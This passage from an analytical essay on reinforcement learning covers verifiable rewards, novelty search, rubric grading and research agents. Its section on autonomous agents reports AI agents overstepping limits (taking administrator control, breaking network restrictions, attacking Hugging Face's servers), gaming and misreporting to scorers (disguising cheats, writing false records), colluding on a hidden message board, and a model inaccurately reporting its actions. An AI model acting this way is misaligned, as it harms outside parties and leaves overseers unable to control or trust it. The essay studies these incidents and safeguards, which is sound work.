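RL's continued success also casts some doubt on the pessimistic reading. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to reconcile Ord's reasoning with RL's results. Its author at first agreed with Ord, then found the results increasingly hard to square with his reasoning. Ord guesses that RL makes models very good at the tasks they train on but does little to broaden their abilities. DeepMind's game-playing programs had this limitation, as learning one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. If Ord is right, we should expect the largest gains in subjects where a program can check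 the answers, and fewer surprising gains elsewhere.

In a separate paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that RL training typically needs 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computing when it answers. He thinks RL progressed quickly because it started with so little computing, and that increases on this scale will soon be impractical.

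### Mathematics in late 2026

AI's results in mathematics have improved greatly since R1. The research organisation Epoch AI runs a test called FrontierMath, whose hardest tier consists of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. When Epoch introduced that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the only problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had since corrected and shortened the test, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but corrections can't account for a difference of this size.

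In October 2026, OpenAI went beyond tests with known answers by publishing 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI cautions that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

Verifiable rewards very probably played a large part in these results. Ord attributes the dramatic improvement in reasoning between OpenAI's earlier models and o1, o3 and GPT-5 to large amounts of RL on top of pretraining. But a final score combines the effects of pretraining, worked examples, RL, and the time and tools a model has while it works on a problem, so we can't tell from the score how much RL contributed. With DeepSeek, we can compare the same model before and after RL. Outsiders can't do this for Astra or the unreleased model, because they don't have the base models or the details of the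 training. They also can't repeat Yue's experiment to see whether the base model would have found one of the 722 proofs in a thousand attempts.

Mathematicians had not published most of what a new proof contains, so it seems unlikely that a model produced it by imitation alone. This suggests that some kind of search or trial and error was important, but we can't tell from this whether it happened during training or while the model was working on the problem.

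DeepSeek lacked a reward for proofs when it left them out of R1-Zero's training. Lean could also supply that reward, since its checker accepts valid formal proofs and rejects invalid ones. But the checker can't check whether the formal statement matches what a mathematician meant, or whether the theorem was worth proving.

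## Open-ended work: tasks without an answer key

Much work, like choosing which theorems to prove, has no correct answer to check a result against. A task is open-ended if it has many acceptable results, if the criteria for a good result emerge only during the work, or if its value lies in finding something nobody specified. For example, thousands of different budgeting apps would satisfy the same request, and the client may realise what she wanted only when she sees a draft. Scientific research usually meets all three conditions.

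### A maze where getting closer didn't help

If nobody can specify the result, a designer might reward whatever looks like progress. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) showed how badly this can go wrong, using a simulated robot in a maze. The maze has an exit, so the task isn't open-ended, but the exit makes success easy to count.

They evolved neural networks to steer the robot. An evolutionary algorithm scores every network in a population, then makes slightly altered copies of the best ones. This isn't RL, but the score works like a reward because it determines which behaviour becomes more common.

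One version of the experiment scored each robot by how close to the exit it finished. Another ignored the exit and scored novelty, the average squared distance between the robot's final position and the nearest final positions of other robots, past and present. If the three nearest had finished 1, 2 and 3 units away, the novelty would be 4.7, and if they had finished 10, 11 and 12 units away, it would be 121.7. A third version assigned scores at random. Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times in each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 trials per run.

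| Score | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 runs (56,334 trials on average) | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 (18,274 trials) | 39 of 40 (35,109 trials) |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Scoring robots by closeness to the exit failed because both mazes have dead ends that are near the exit but walled off from it. Suppose a dead end stops 10 units from the exit, while the real route passes through a corner 60 units away. A robot that reaches the corner has made progress, but it scores 50 points less than one stuck in the dead end, so it leaves no descendants. Under the novelty score, robots that finish in the dead end score poorly once a few others have finished there, while the first robot to reach the corner scores highly.

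*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes from such results that the more ambitious the goal, the less measuring closeness to it helps the search. This seems plausible for research, where the early steps towards a discovery may look nothing like it. Lehman and Stanley also found an advantage for novelty search outside mazes. In 50 runs with a two-legged robot, it produced controllers that walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when they rewarded distance.

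Rewarding novelty also has limits. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the maze, robots could earn novelty by wandering into empty space. The novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and the search that rewarded closeness to the exit solved it in 2. The designer also has to choose which differences count as novel. Final position was a good choice for a maze, but when they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, the novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. If the task were writing an essay, a random string of letters would be highly novel. Novelty also gives no reason to improve a solution once the search has found it, or to stop searching, so they still had to check whether each robot had reached the exit.

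### Novelty as a reward

Someone who thinks reward is enough can answer that novelty is a reward too. Lehman and Stanley say that the two versions differed only in their "reward scheme", and they relate novelty to earlier work on curiosity in RL. Yang and colleagues list this kind of intrinsic motivation as a standard way to make a model explore in their survey of RL for language models.

I think this reply shows that the maze doesn't refute reward. Closeness to the exit measured partial progress rather than the goal itself, and it failed for the same reason that rewarding a chess program for taking pieces does. A reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else would have matched the goal. But every robot would then have scored 0 until one reached the exit, so the search would have gone about as well as it did with random scores.

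The reply has two drawbacks. The same final position earns less each time a robot reaches it, so novelty depends on the whole history of the search, like the music player's reward. And the number used to train the robot no longer measures whether it reached the exit.

### Grading with a rubric

A program could recognise success in the maze, but it can't judge a medical answer or a web app as easily, so developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, turned rubrics into a training signal in four steps.

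1. Writing the criteria. For each question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes between 7 and 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. Grading. A second model reads each attempt and judges whether it meets each criterion.
3. Combining. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the attempt meets, divided by the total weight of all of them. The weights are 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.
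4. Training. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, favours those that score above the group's average.

Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric has one criterion of each kind. Telling the user to call an ambulance is essential, naming the warning signs is important, using plain language is optional, and suggesting the user wait until morning is a pitfall. The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance and avoids the pitfall scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, the same as an answer that meets every criterion except the ambulance. In a weighted sum, a criterion is essential in the ordinary sense of the word only if its weight exceeds all the others combined.

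Gunjal and colleagues also had the grader read the whole rubric and give one mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, though we can't see how the grader balanced the criteria. A verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion, "the answer is correct".

They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. Doctors had written the HealthBench rubrics. The rubric versions in this table used the single overall mark.

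| What the model learned from | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics and showing the grader a good answer both helped, and combining them gave the best result. The method therefore works best when somebody has already answered the question well, and that answer serves as a partial answer key. HealthBench scores answers against criteria, as the training did, so multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science are a more independent test. On those, a model trained with rubrics on science questions scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on an unaided grader's marks.

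Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which rubrics penalised spurious steps in mathematical reasoning. A reward for the final answer, such as R1-Zero's, would not have penalised those steps.

### Locating the fault

A rubric produces many judgements, and adding them up discards most of the information in them. If a web app fails because its "clear" button does nothing, a low total indicates only that something in several hundred lines of code was wrong. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of this information.

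Their reward gives an app 0 if its format or code is invalid, 0.1 if the code is valid but would crash, and between 0.2 and 1 if it would run, depending on which requirements it meets. For example, a running app with penalties totaling 0.25 for unmet requirements earns 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.8. These levels let training distinguish an app that nearly works from one that is far from working.

The grader also traces each failure to the code that probably caused it. If an app scores below its group's average, training pushes three times as hard against the code at fault and 1.5 times as hard against closely related code. If a faulty app still scores above average, the faulty code gets no extra reinforcement, while the rest gets 20% more. Karpathy complained that RL judges every step by the final result, and this method addresses his complaint more directly than averaging over many attempts.

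Jin and colleagues applied the method to a model that had already learned from examples. The model's pass rate on MiniAppBench, a test of interactive web apps, rose by 14.4 percentage points to 41.25%, so more than half the apps still failed. The grader mostly predicts an app's behavior from its code, so it could miss a fault that a user would find with one click.

### Putting the criteria in order

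*EvoIdeator* (2026), from Huawei and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, trains a small model to write research proposals and tries to keep minor criteria from outweighing major ones. A grader checks five primary criteria, which are grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, awareness of risks and a sound method. It also checks four secondary criteria, which are layout, writing, length and innovation.

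The reward formula as printed doesn't follow this order. A proposal that meets at least four primary criteria earns one point for each primary criterion it meets. Any other proposal earns one point for each criterion it meets, primary or secondary. A proposal that meets all five primary criteria therefore earns 5, while one that meets three of them and all four secondary ones earns 7. If the training code matches the formula, a model that maximised the reward would leave two primary criteria unmet.

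The grader also writes specific criticisms, and the model revises its proposal in response. Another language model judged the results on 96 test cases. The trained model's revised proposals met the risk criterion 35% of the time and the method criterion 58% of the time, compared with 19% and 39% for the same model without the training. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, did better on method (72%) and feasibility (54% against 31%), despite the claim in the abstract that the small model outperforms larger ones on key criteria.

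Much of the improvement came from the criticism itself. The untrained model included a clear problem statement in 5% of its first drafts and 91% of its revisions. For open-ended work, a sentence about what is wrong can be more useful than a score, at least when the model can already interpret the sentence.

### Keeping more than one good answer

RL also tends to narrow the range of answers a model produces, as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. This matters more when a task has many good answers. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from Google DeepMind, argues that a model should vary its answers because it doesn't know exactly what the user wants.

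Suppose half the people who ask for a birthday poem want a funny one and half want a tender one. A model that always writes funny poems and a model that chooses the tone of each poem by coin toss both satisfy 50% of users on average, so ordinary RL rewards them equally. GX-Chen and colleagues instead have the model write several poems, draw one possible user at random, and count only the best poem for that user. With two poems, the always-funny model still scores 0.5, but the coin-tossing model scores 0.75 because both its poems are the wrong kind only a quarter of the time.

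If there are several equally likely rewards, each with its own single correct answer, the best policy provably gives each answer equally often. Unlike a bonus for variety, the method doesn't encourage bad poems merely because they are different.

Doina Precup, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", is one of the researchers behind this objective, which drops the assumption of one fixed reward. Training still maximises a single number, but that number now scores a set of answers for a user whose preferences are uncertain. Somebody still has to supply the range of things users might want. A model trained on funny and tender poems won't learn that some people want other kinds.

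### What graders miss

Nearly all these methods depend on a language model as the grader. *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists three known faults in such graders: they favour answers in their own style, they may prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt, and their scores are poorly calibrated.

A detailed rubric helps with some of this. Gunjal and colleagues gave grader models pairs of medical answers, one approved by a practitioner and one they had deliberately made worse. Rubrics helped graders of every size choose the approved answer more often, and the smallest improved most.

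But the easiest criteria to check concern the surface of the text, and a model can learn to meet those without improving the substance. *EvoIdeator*'s rubric requires exactly three bullet points on limitations, and three trivial limitations would satisfy that item as well as three serious ones. A grader can also confirm that a proposal names a dataset and a baseline without knowing whether the experiment would work. Graders trained on people's preferences have a similar weakness. They tend to give higher scores for length and formatting, so a model can exploit them by writing longer answers with more headings.

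Jiang and colleagues try to train a model without a grader. They reward its reasoning for making a good reference text more probable, and they also count each "wait" or "but" that is followed by a rise in that probability. A model could exploit the count by reconsidering endlessly, so they pass it through a function that levels off. At one scale setting, the first useful reconsideration adds 0.76, the second 0.20 and the third 0.03.

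Jiang and colleagues' method removes the grader's preferences from training, but it needs a reference text for every prompt. A brilliant story would receive little reward if it did not make the reference story more likely. The researchers still used language models to judge whether the resulting stories were good.

### Two research questions, two rejections

Research is a harder test of graders, because a paper can meet every formal requirement and still contribute nothing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and the people who had spent months on each question graded the agents' results.

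Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their literature reviews impressed the human researchers, who found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own.

Both papers failed anyway, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong accept. The agents had abandoned their best ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

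Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The new agent improved on the earlier one by finding real data to work with, but it used up its budget in just over two days and, like the earlier agent, made no original contribution.

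Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and already had their own answers in mind, and some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. I doubt bias explains scores this low. But the experiments tested particular models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat them with newer ones, including Opus 5.

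### What could have trained the missing judgement

The agents mainly lacked a sense of when the evidence against an idea was strong enough to drop it, and when a paper was good enough to submit. RL could teach this only if good judgement received more reward than bad.

Conference acceptance would be an obvious but unreliable reward. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A developer could also submit hundreds of weak papers and count the ones accepted by luck.

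The original researchers' grades are much better informed, but each review takes days. The two main runs also used more than $1,000 of model time each. At that rate, 5.3 million attempts, the number R1-Zero made at its maths and programming problems, would cost over $5 billion, excluding the reviews.

AI reviewers are cheap enough to use in RL, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable one could bring quick progress. Their experiments can't show whether they had a reliable reviewer, because both papers deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdict as one that understood them. Under GRPO, the model would learn nothing from a reviewer that gave every draft the same low score. Developers could check whether an AI reviewer is reliable by testing it on a mixture of strong and weak papers that experts had already judged carefully.

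Part of research judgement may be easier to train. A developer could take hypotheses that large experiments have already confirmed or refuted, let an agent run a small test of each, and reward it for correctly predicting the large experiment's result. An agent that kept dropping good hypotheses on weak evidence would score badly. This task has an answer key, but the agent might remember some of the published results, and the training wouldn't teach it which questions are worth asking.

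### Two definitions of open-endedness

Whether reward can produce open-ended work depends partly on how "open-ended" is defined. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) describes a definition that Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which a system is open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable. Novel means that the observer is less certain about later products than about current ones. Learnable means that studying the current ones helps the observer predict the later ones. By this definition, a clock is learnable but not open-ended, because it never produces anything novel. Random static isn't open-ended either, because it can't be learned.

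The definition doesn't restrict how the system is trained. A chess expert who followed AlphaZero's training might well have found its later games hard to predict, but easier to predict after studying the earlier ones. If so, AlphaZero, which was trained on a single reward, was open-ended for that expert, at least until it stopped improving.

Zhu and Van Roy object that a system can keep producing novel and learnable things without getting better at anything. They define open-endedness by reward instead. The bit-equivalent of a reward level is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action that achieves that level on average. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

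By this definition, the lock with twenty switches isn't open-ended, because once an agent has learned the 20 bits that identify the right setting, it has nothing useful left to learn. Zhu and Van Roy prove that any environment with a finite number of actions limits how much an agent can usefully learn.

Their example of an open-ended environment amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. The agent turns on as many as it likes and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. About 16% of the values are positive, but the average is −1, so turning on an unknown switch loses a point on average. A switch whose value the agent has learned is worth about 0.08 on average, because the agent can leave it off unless the value is positive. The agent therefore has to learn about roughly 12 more switches to gain each additional point, and there are always more to learn about.

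Zhu and Van Roy prove that a variant remains open-ended even when the agent receives only a pass or a fail. So neither definition rules out a solution based on reward, and Zhu and Van Roy's can't be stated without a reward. But in the row of switches, the environment scores every attempt, and what counts as a better result never changes. A research agent works under those conditions only if somebody first finds a way to score research.

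## Autonomous agents: what the task score left out

An agent that can run programs and reach a network can waste money on a poor research paper, but it can also damage other people's property. Developers mostly train such agents with verifiable rewards, such as a score for passing a test. The score measures whether the agent achieved its goal, but usually not whether it used only the systems it was allowed to, did only what its user authorised and gave up when it should have.

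AlphaZero didn't need such limits, because its designers set the probability of every illegal move to zero. Nobody can list all the forbidden actions on a computer, because the same command may be routine on one machine and a break-in on another. An agent with real tools can act outside its task, whereas earlier kinds of reward hacking, such as flattering users or meeting a rubric with trivial points, stayed within it. An OpenAI program playing the racing game CoastRunners in 2016 also stayed within its task when it steered its boat around a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

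### What the training had rewarded

In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described two tasks from the training of its recent models. In the first, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw in the setup that gave it access to the hidden copy, and submitted that copy. In the second, an agent had to publish a post on a test website with an "updated" time of exactly noon on a certain date. The website had no way to set the time, so the agent took administrator control of the machine and changed the time from there. In cases like these, the model received a positive reward because the result met the scoring criteria.

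OpenAI later searched its records and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind its most persistent research model. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common in the one run for which OpenAI published a trend.

Tasks that nobody can complete honestly make this worse. OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used, but DeepSeek's method of comparing attempts shows the effect. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a task, and eight honest attempts and one cheating attempt pass. The cheating attempt has an advantage of +0.88, the same as each honest success. If the task can't be completed honestly and only the cheating attempt passes, its advantage is +3.87. Training then reinforces cheating more than four times as strongly, with no honest successes to reinforce alongside it.

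OpenAI set some impossible tasks by accident. In May 2026, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. After working for a long time, it tried to break through the network restrictions. OpenAI says it tries to repair such tasks, but that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. It also says that developers often want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it difficult to draw the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable ones.

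### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on several models. Each agent received a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

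METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a second account of what happened. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a research group, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. They report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them found an unintended way to leave messages for one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on its production servers and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four private code repositories.

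About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

Impossible tasks were again important. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. If that holds for the tasks too, at least 269 of them can't be solved as intended, and models must have passed about 70 of those some other way.

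The instructions limited each agent to the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. But OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. They could have passed by submitting that flag, but they didn't because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate.

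OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks online. METR concludes that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, because records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face might have shown how it scored them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, says this was the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning, though some were looking for solutions or for shared tools and passwords. METR's reading fits the circumstances better, because many of the agents had already concluded that their task had no legitimate solution, and they already had the flags.

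The evidence for either interpretation is imperfect. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They found that it made errors and adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Since the same model had taken part in the attack, they couldn't rule out that it misled them.

The score also gave the agents no reason to stop. An agent that reported its task as impossible would have failed, just like one that submitted nothing, so an agent with computing time left could only gain by continuing. OpenAI found that agents that could work longer were more likely to join the message board. People also missed a chance to stop the agents. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to halt it.

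### Whether the agents were pursuing reward

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward usually shapes a system without becoming its goal. These agents may therefore not have come to want a high score.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". The robot may eventually learn that the button causes this strengthening. But no press has strengthened a plan to seize the button, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to form one. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses the reward over the completed task when it can have only one of them. A robot that likes clean floors would choose the completed task.

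Turner answers the objection that training selects whichever agents get the most reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much as one that seeks reward. When researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, it learned to run to the right. Seeking the coin would have earned the same reward, so the reward did not determine which habit the agent learned.

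A note Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from its rewards, without a model of the environment. The argument therefore covers GRPO but not AlphaZero, which uses search. Others think most methods fall outside it. A forum post called *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments to settle the matter.

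The two training tasks fit Turner's account easily. Probing the system led to reward, so it became more common without the agents needing to want reward. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. The agents worked so hard to deceive a scorer that they seem to have been pursuing reward. But Turner's definition depends on whether agents would give up the score to complete the task, and these agents didn't have that choice because the task was impossible.

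Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. This is odd behaviour for an agent that pursues only its own score. METR notes that OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, so the agents may have kept a habit that training had rewarded, even where it no longer brought a reward. But other agents recruited many of these volunteers from among those with little computing time left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. One agent removed its own experiment minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

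Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested the question more directly. The study, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

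grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the leadership prefers it

If the first copy used the style 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about 0, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions from an RL run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set those parties against each other and left out the grader, the gap stayed near 0. As a check, they tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after another group had trained it to hack rewards. Its gap rose from 33 points to 86 on one style.

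They also give an example that comes close to Turner's definition. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

These results support Turner's account of how reward works but weaken his forecast. He wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about graders and rewards, so some of its early attempts can include reasoning about what the grader will score highly. If those attempts score well, training will strengthen that reasoning by the process Turner describes. But the study doesn't establish that reward becomes a model's main goal. Its measure can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it for some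 other purpose, and the tested versions had not had the safety training that a released model receives.

The difference matters most for honesty. In one test, an agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without that tool. For the late version of the model, keeping the promise depended heavily on whether its documents said that graders reward honesty or completed tasks. The early version was much less affected. An honest model and a model that expects graders to reward honesty will earn the same reward during training, so the reward can't distinguish them.

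### Better scores and limits outside the score

A defender of reward can reply that these are faults of particular tasks and scores. OpenAI set tasks with no solution and rewarded some agents for breaking into systems. If it had removed those tasks and penalised the break-ins, training would have reinforced different behaviour. Neither the reward hypothesis nor the reward-is-enough hypothesis implies that a badly chosen reward will produce good results. The agents were also very capable. OpenAI had trained its models to share out work through an official tool, and these agents did the same on a message board they had improvised. Some also began signing their messages there to prove who had written them.

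OpenAI accepts much of this reply. It plans to add reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour throughout RL, to train its models to be more honest about their actions, and to intervene in training when misbehaviour passes set thresholds.

But a penalty works only if it is large enough and reliable enough. Suppose an agent on an impossible task has a 20% chance of passing if it breaks the rules. With a reward of 1 for passing, breaking the rules is worth 0.2 on average and giving up is worth 0. If a monitor catches one breach in ten and subtracts 1, breaking the rules is still worth 0.1. To make giving up the better option, the developer has to catch more than one breach in five or raise the penalty above 2.

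Alternatively, the developer could give the agent a reward of 0.3 for reporting that a task is impossible. This makes honesty the best choice on the impossible task, but the agent would also get more reward on average by giving up on any difficult task where its chance of success was below 30%. To avoid that, the developer would need to know which tasks were impossible, and OpenAI had trouble finding that out.

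The ExploitGym agents also show that a stricter check can redirect cheating instead of ending it. They tried to deceive the scorer because they expected it to be stricter than it was. At least 96 of the transcripts contain false records of what an agent had done. The ones METR found were small tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automatic scorer rather than people. During training, unless a check caught every cheat, it would reward the cheats that are hardest to detect, even if it caught most of the others.

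Written instructions may help more than expected. After the incident, OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the software and standing instructions from its public products could reduce attacks on outside systems more than a hundredfold. The model's training had not changed, so its behaviour evidently depended on more than the rewards it had received. But even a hundredfold reduction, which would leave seven attackers out of 700, may not be enough when agents share what they find. One agent found the weakness in Hugging Face's systems that hundreds of others then used.

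OpenAI announced changes in four areas, only one of which is how it trains its models. The other three are containment, monitoring and incident response, which don't require the model to have learned the limit. Waymo's separate check on every proposed path works the same way. OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

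The tension between persistence and restraint soon appeared in GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond what its user had authorised without checking first.

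Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* reports more of the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without help, and less "lazy". Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when it meets an obstacle, which is similar to choosing how much reward an agent should get for giving up.

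OpenAI has not published the rewards it used for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether those rewards caused the decline, or whether the training included the changes OpenAI had promised in August. But OpenAI acted on the warning signs before the public had access, which it had not done with the GPT-4o update.

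## What theories of general intelligence add to reward

OpenAI's faulty scorer is weak evidence about what a perfect reward could achieve. Researchers who study general intelligence mostly set such faults aside and ask what any agent would need in order to do well in an unfamiliar world. They disagree about how much of this a reward signal can provide, partly because they define intelligence differently.

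### Reward in every computable world

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed dozens of informal definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this precise, they needed a way to tell an agent its goal. Language works for people, but they couldn't assume that every agent would understand it, so they used reward, much as a trainer uses food with a dog. Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

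Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment, including its rule for giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The sum runs over every such environment that a computer program could simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. This weighting applies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

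Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits:

| Environment | Weight | Reward to a general learner | Reward to a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.125 | 0.001 |

The specialist is perfect at the hardest task but scores less than a hundredth as much. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which would score very low because it can only play chess.

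AIXI, which Hutter described in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible score. Before each action, it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It calculates what each program predicts for every course of action, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate curiosity bonus, because it explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward later.

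AIXI's only goal is to maximize reward, but most of its machinery is for prediction. That machinery can't exist, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Researchers, including David Silver, have built a limited approximation that learned simple games such as a version of Pac-Man. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, cites recent work showing that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. It suggests that pretraining on internet text is a limited approximation of such a predictor, to which an AIXI-like system would add planning. The report treats it as an open question whether RL teaches today's models to plan in this way.

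No experiment can refute a definition, but a measure of intelligence is of little use if its rankings are arbitrary. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that these rankings can be arbitrary because they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language, or more exactly with the choice of universal Turing machine. This variation hardly matters for many purposes, since translating between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but it can be disastrous for AIXI.

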